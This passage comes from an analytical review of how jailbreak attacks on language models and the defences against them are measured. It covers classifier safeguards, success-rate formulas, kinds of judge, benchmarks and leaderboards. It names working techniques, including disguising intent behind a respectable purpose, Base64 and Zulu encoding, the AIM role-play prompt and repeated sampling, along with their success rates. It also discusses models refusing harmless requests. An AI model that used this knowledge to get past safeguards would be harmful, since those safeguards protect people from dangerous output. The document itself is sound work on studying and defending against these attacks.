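That version refused too many harmless requests. In automated tests, a later version blocked over 95% of attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug-bounty contest found one universal jailbreak against it.

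In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced part of the weakness to judging inputs and outputs separately, because an answer in coded language can look harmless without the question. Their replacement evaluates both together. To save computing power, a probe first checks every exchange using activations the model has already computed. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a larger classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes.

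In about 1,700 hours of attacks on this system, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required. This is strong evidence against the survey's view that defences during use must be slow and weak against complex attacks. The probe also does not fit neatly into the survey's division, since it needs training and reads the model's internals but leaves the weights unchanged.

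Some of the reported improvements are less certain. The new system had one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts and an intermediate version had two in 226,000, which is too few to rank them. The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% reported in the first paper. Experts outside the bounty programme also used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for another intermediate version.

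Outside testers also report both progress and remaining weakness. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Protection also depends heavily on the company. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four leading models under identical conditions. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

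### Locating the stage that fails

A developer can't tell from overall results like these which safeguard to repair. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) proposed sorting safeguards into four checkpoints, according to whether they check the input or the output and whether they look at literal wording or intent. In the shop, a literal output check would catch "you have 60 days", but only an intent check would catch "you have until the end of next season", which misleads the customer without giving a number.

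They wrote 13 kinds of disguise, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. The table gives the weighted success rate, which counts a partial answer as a third or two thirds of a full one.

| Checkpoint targeted | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Input, literal | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Input, intent | 62% | 45% | 72% |
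| Output, literal | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Output, intent | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Distorted spelling, which the survey counts among the ciphers, worked slightly worse than asking plainly, apparently because the models treated it as a warning sign. Giving a request a respectable purpose worked far better. The models' main weakness was therefore in judging intent, which more word filters would do little to fix.

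The results for the output checkpoints are harder to interpret. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge that those prompts also disguised their intent, so the high rates combine failures at both stages. They call the pipeline an abstraction because safety training affects every stage at once. They also could not see the companies' actual filters, and a model with no output filter could produce the same figures. A developer who can switch each safeguard on and off could run a much cleaner test.

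## How robustness is measured

Most percentages in research on jailbreaks are attack success rates (ASRs). Lin and colleagues give the usual formula:

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

Here D is the set of test requests, |D| is the number of requests in it, and Qᵢ is one attack. I(Qᵢ) is 1 if a judge decides the attack succeeded and 0 if not. If 30 of 50 attacks succeed, the ASR is 60%. Two studies can apply this formula to the same model and get very different results because they choose different requests, judges and numbers of attempts.

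### What counts as success

Lin and colleagues find three dimensions of attack success in the literature. Obedience means the model does what the request asks instead of refusing. Relevance and fluency mean the response addresses the request in coherent language. Harmfulness means the content is dangerous. Studies check one of these dimensions or combine several.

Given the earlier request for a message that asks a pensioner for a bank password, the model might apologise, decline to help with fraud, and then write the message anyway. Lin and colleagues call this partial compliance, and the attack is successful despite the apology. In a partial refusal, the model might open with "Sure, here is your message" but then write a polite note that could deceive nobody, so the attack fails.

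Researchers use four kinds of judge:

- Phrase matching is a program that looks for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. It is fast and easy to explain, but it gets both partial compliance and partial refusal wrong.
- A prompted model, often GPT-4, reads the response and classifies or scores it. It can take meaning into account, but it is expensive, and its provider may change it so that nobody can repeat the test. Shah and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 often passed unsafe text as safe.
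- Trained classifiers are smaller models built for this one task. They cost less, but their accuracy depends on their training data.
- Human reviewers are the standard against which researchers check the other judges. They are too slow for large tests, and they sometimes disagree with one another.

### Requests, transfer and over-refusal

Lin and colleagues sort benchmarks, the shared sets of test requests, into three groups. Comprehensive benchmarks cover many risks. SALAD-Bench, for example, has about 30,000 questions in 65 categories. Specialised benchmarks each cover one concern, such as the misuse of chemistry and biology (SciMT-Safety). The third group, which includes AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, tests how well attacks and defences work.

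AdvBench is popular but repetitive. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted 24 questions about bombs in it. Repetition makes a test less informative than its size suggests, since a model that reliably refuses to discuss bombs gets credit for the same refusal many times. The StrongREJECT paper argues that earlier tests often overstated the success of jailbreaks. Its benchmark uses new questions and has GPT-4 score each answer for refusal, specificity and convincingness, so a vague answer earns little credit even if the model didn't refuse.

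Benchmarks for vision-language models add images. SafeBench has 500 questions on ten topics that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Another set has 5,040 samples that pair malicious questions with matching images. RTVLM has 5,200 items on faithfulness, privacy, safety and fairness, each with a reference answer and a label saying whether the question is safe to answer. That label matters because a test with only harmful questions can't detect over-refusal.

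A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. To test for over-refusal, XSTest has human reviewers record how often a model refuses its 450 prompts. A typical failure is refusing to explain how to "kill" a process on a computer. Shi and colleagues (2024) traced such refusals to models giving too much weight to alarming words, and found that a system prompt stressing safety made this worse. Evaluating a defence therefore requires over-refusal tests and ordinary helpfulness benchmarks as well as ASR.

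Transferability is how far an attack's success on one model carries over to others. Lin and colleagues value it as a sign that an attack is universal. But transfer rates mean little without knowing how often the model answers the same requests with no attack. Chu and colleagues developed attack prompts on the open model Vicuna and tried them on eight others. Prompts from GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, succeeded 35% of the time, while the requests alone succeeded 40% of the time. The best method, LAA, which starts from a human-written template, reached 63%. Lin and colleagues write that stronger models tend to have lower success rates for the same attack. In direct attacks, however, Chu and colleagues found the highest average success rate, 75%, on the very capable DeepSeek-V3, and the lowest, 26%, on a small Llama 3.1 model.

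### The same attacks under two judges

The survey reproduces another group's table of seven attacks on two models, with and without six defences. The table gives each result twice, scored once by phrase matching and once by a model judge, so it shows how much the results depend on the scoring method.

On Vicuna-13B with no defence, GCG scores 92% by phrase matching and 14% by the model judge. GPTFuzzer, which rewrites known jailbreak templates, scores 78% and 92%, so which attack ranks higher depends on the scoring method. GCG searches for suffixes that make a model open with agreement, and phrase matching counts that opening as a success whether or not anything harmful follows. GPTFuzzer scores higher with the model judge, as it would if Vicuna often gave a warning and then answered anyway.

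The two judging methods differ even more on SmoothLLM, the defence that makes small random changes to the input. On LLaMA-2-7B, adding it raises GCG's score from 8% to 82% by phrase matching, but the score stays at 2% by the model judge. This is probably because the model responds to a garbled request with confusion instead of a stock refusal. Averaged over all seven attacks on Vicuna, SmoothLLM is the worst of the six defences by phrase matching, at 92%, and the best by the model judge, at 9%. A developer relying on phrase matching would therefore reject the defence that worked best. The table doesn't include over-refusal, so it can't show how SmoothLLM affects responses to harmless requests.

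Lin and colleagues conclude from this comparison that gradient-based methods withstand defences better than prompt-based ones. The table below gives each attack's average ASR over the six defences, calculated from their figures. They name AutoDAN and AdvPrompter as gradient-based and appear to count all of the first four attacks as such.

| Attack | Vicuna, phrase matching | Vicuna, model judge | LLaMA-2, phrase matching | LLaMA-2, model judge |
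|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 93% | 17% | 16% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 60% | 52% | 30% |
| AmpleGCG | 99% | 10% | 96% | 29% |
| AdvPrompter | 98% | 20% | 93% | 13% |
| PAIR | 53% | 40% | 26% | 6% |
| TAP | 47% | 31% | 24% | 7% |
| GPTFuzzer | 55% | 70% | 24% | 16% |

The conclusion holds under phrase matching, except for GCG on LLaMA-2. Under the model judge, it fails on Vicuna, where GPTFuzzer leads and three of the four gradient-based methods come last, and the results on LLaMA-2 are mixed. AutoDAN does well throughout, but the survey elsewhere describes two methods of that name, one based on GCG and one that evolves human-written templates, and doesn't specify which one these results are for. If they are for the template version, the results support gradient-based methods even less.

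The other comparison cited in the survey found the opposite. It tested nine attacks on GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama, and templates did better. GPTFuzzer succeeded every time against GPT-3.5, while AutoDAN and GCG had average success rates of about 20% to 40%. Lin and colleagues don't try to reconcile the two results, though they say in their closing recommendations that differing definitions of success make comparisons inconsistent.

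Chu and colleagues' results support neither side. They ran eight defences at once, mostly filters, and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GCG's success rate fell to 2%, and AutoDAN's and GPTFuzzer's fell to zero, but PAIR and TAP, which have a language model rewrite the prompt, still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time. One of the filters, Prompt-Guard, alone stopped nearly every attack built on known templates. Which attack is most robust seems to depend mainly on which defences the researchers chose.

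### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. To define that probability, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they want to generalise about, how they combine several attempts into one result, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access and resources.

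A comparison of two attack success rates (ASRs) is sound if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that lacks it because it compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair with any number of patients. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures the quantity it stands for.

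The number of attempts is a common source of incoherence. Suppose a model answers a harmful request 2% of the time, and each try is independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The survey includes two kinds of definition, one that counts each request once and one that samples several responses, but no warning that their results aren't comparable. One researcher could report 2% and another 64% for the same model and request.

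This problem affects one of the survey's most striking figures. Lin and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2023) raised the ASR from 9% to more than 95% by varying decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. For each request, Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings, drew eight responses from each, and used a scoring model to select the most harmful of the 392. They also compared their method with GCG on a LLaMA-2 model and reported an ASR of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, but they had allowed GCG only one response per request.

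Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two LLaMA-2 models, drawing 49 responses at every setting. The attack success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings allowed more randomness.

A small example shows how both can happen. A model is given ten harmful requests. At a low temperature, it always answers two of them and never answers the other eight. At a high temperature, it answers each of the ten 20% of the time. The single-try ASR is 20% in both cases, but the ASR over 50 tries is still 20% at the low temperature and nearly 100% at the high one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, in which higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave more requests some chance of succeeding.

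They did not retest the 9% and 95% figures, and they tested only two models, so their findings may not hold for others. Still, their results suggest that much of the rise came from repeated attempts. The results also weaken the survey's explanation that developers had done safety training only for the default settings, since most other settings were no less safe on a single attempt. The danger remains, because anyone with an open model can easily generate hundreds of responses and keep the worst.

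Repeating a request many times can also work nearly as well as more elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had published and put each one to a LLaMA-2 model 50 times at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of Chu and colleagues' 17 attacks had succeeded on 88% of requests to that model, and most of the others on less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical, but if a new attack does no better than repeating the plain request, there is little evidence that it helps.

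### Errors in the requests and the judge

A robustness test can be invalid if its requests aren't harmful, because a model's answer to an allowed request isn't evidence about its safety. In *JailbreakRadar*, models answered 42% of the requests with no attack. The rate was 3% for illegal activities but 86% for political activities and 83% for adult content. Chu and colleagues suggest that developers paid less attention to categories that seem less harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found a simpler explanation, which is that many were innocent, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In their judgment, only one of the ten political requests clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

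Judges cause a subtler error. If α is the true probability of success, the expected ASR for a single try is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models with a true rate of 50%. On one model's responses, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the ASR comes out at 60%. On the other's, it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, and the ASR is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, and they are equally safe, yet one looks clearly worse.

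Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an extreme case, phrase matching seems to produce far more false successes with the SmoothLLM defence than without it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

### Which attacks work best

Lin and colleagues also rank their four attack families in general terms, without citing figures or studies. They write that completion compliance worked well at first but has become less effective, that instruction indirection varies in effectiveness but works for longer, that generalization glide is "particularly powerful", and that model manipulation achieves "remarkable success rates when applicable". Elsewhere they report that giving GPT-4 a persona raised one attack success rate from under 1% to over 40%, and that fine-tuning raised rates of harmful output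 from under 10% to over 80%. These figures come from separate studies with different requests, models and judges, so they can't support a ranking.

*JailbreakRadar* comes closer to a common measurement because it uses one judge and the same requests for nine models. Its results for generalization glide show that "particularly powerful" is true of some of these attacks on some models. On average, requests encoded in Base64 succeeded 16% of the time and requests in Zulu 30%, both below the 42% for plain requests. On GPT-4, which could read both, the rates were 49% and 76%, against 38% for plain requests. AIM, a role-play prompt shared online, always worked on DeepSeek-V3 and never on Llama 3.

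Even this comparison gives some attacks more attempts than others. The Base64 and Zulu attacks used one fixed prompt per request, while PAIR and TAP could revise theirs up to 50 times. The attack that varied sampling settings averaged 68%, but it had 50 responses per request and needed only one to succeed.

The survey's claim about decline has some support. Chu and colleagues retested attacks every two weeks for seven months in 2024. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 that February, every attack except PAIR became less effective, while results on GPT-4 changed little. But the decline also affected role play and coded requests, so it wasn't specific to completion compliance.

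### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) make these choices explicit in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), which defines every experiment by five elements: the model, the attack, the defence, the dataset and the judge. Their software records these elements and the settings so that others can repeat the test, and counts the queries an attack uses.

It also offers seven judges. On plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a small Mistral model had an ASR between 73% and 83% according to the model judges, but 38% according to phrase matching. Phrase matching overstated GCG's success, but here it probably missed many harmful answers, so no single correction would fix it. Hong and colleagues average five GPT-based judges for their main score, which reduces the influence of any one prompt but not of errors that all five share. Their published results cover models without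 attacks or defences, and many of the combined tests were still to come.

The most careful recent comparison of leading models is FAR.AI's leaderboard, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested models on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted universal jailbreaks instead of ranking models by average ASR. A jailbreak is universal here if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. To save money, they first tested each combination on a few requests and dropped the weak combinations.

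This design avoids several of the problems in earlier work. Every model faces the same pool of attacks. Experts reviewed half the requests for harmfulness, and the models refused almost all the technical requests when asked plainly. A response counts as a success only if its automated scores for compliance, relevance and harmful detail all pass a threshold. These scores match the survey's dimensions fairly closely.

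Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's combinations yielded 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that large are unlikely to come from the judge.

Timm and colleagues also checked the judge against 600 human labels. Its verdicts matched the labels on 89% of responses. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. The labelled responses came from slightly older Claude, GPT and Grok models, and there were too few successes on the Claude and GPT models for a good estimate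 of the judge's miss rate on them.

The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, such as PAIR, and doesn't check whether the harmful answers are accurate. It also has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.
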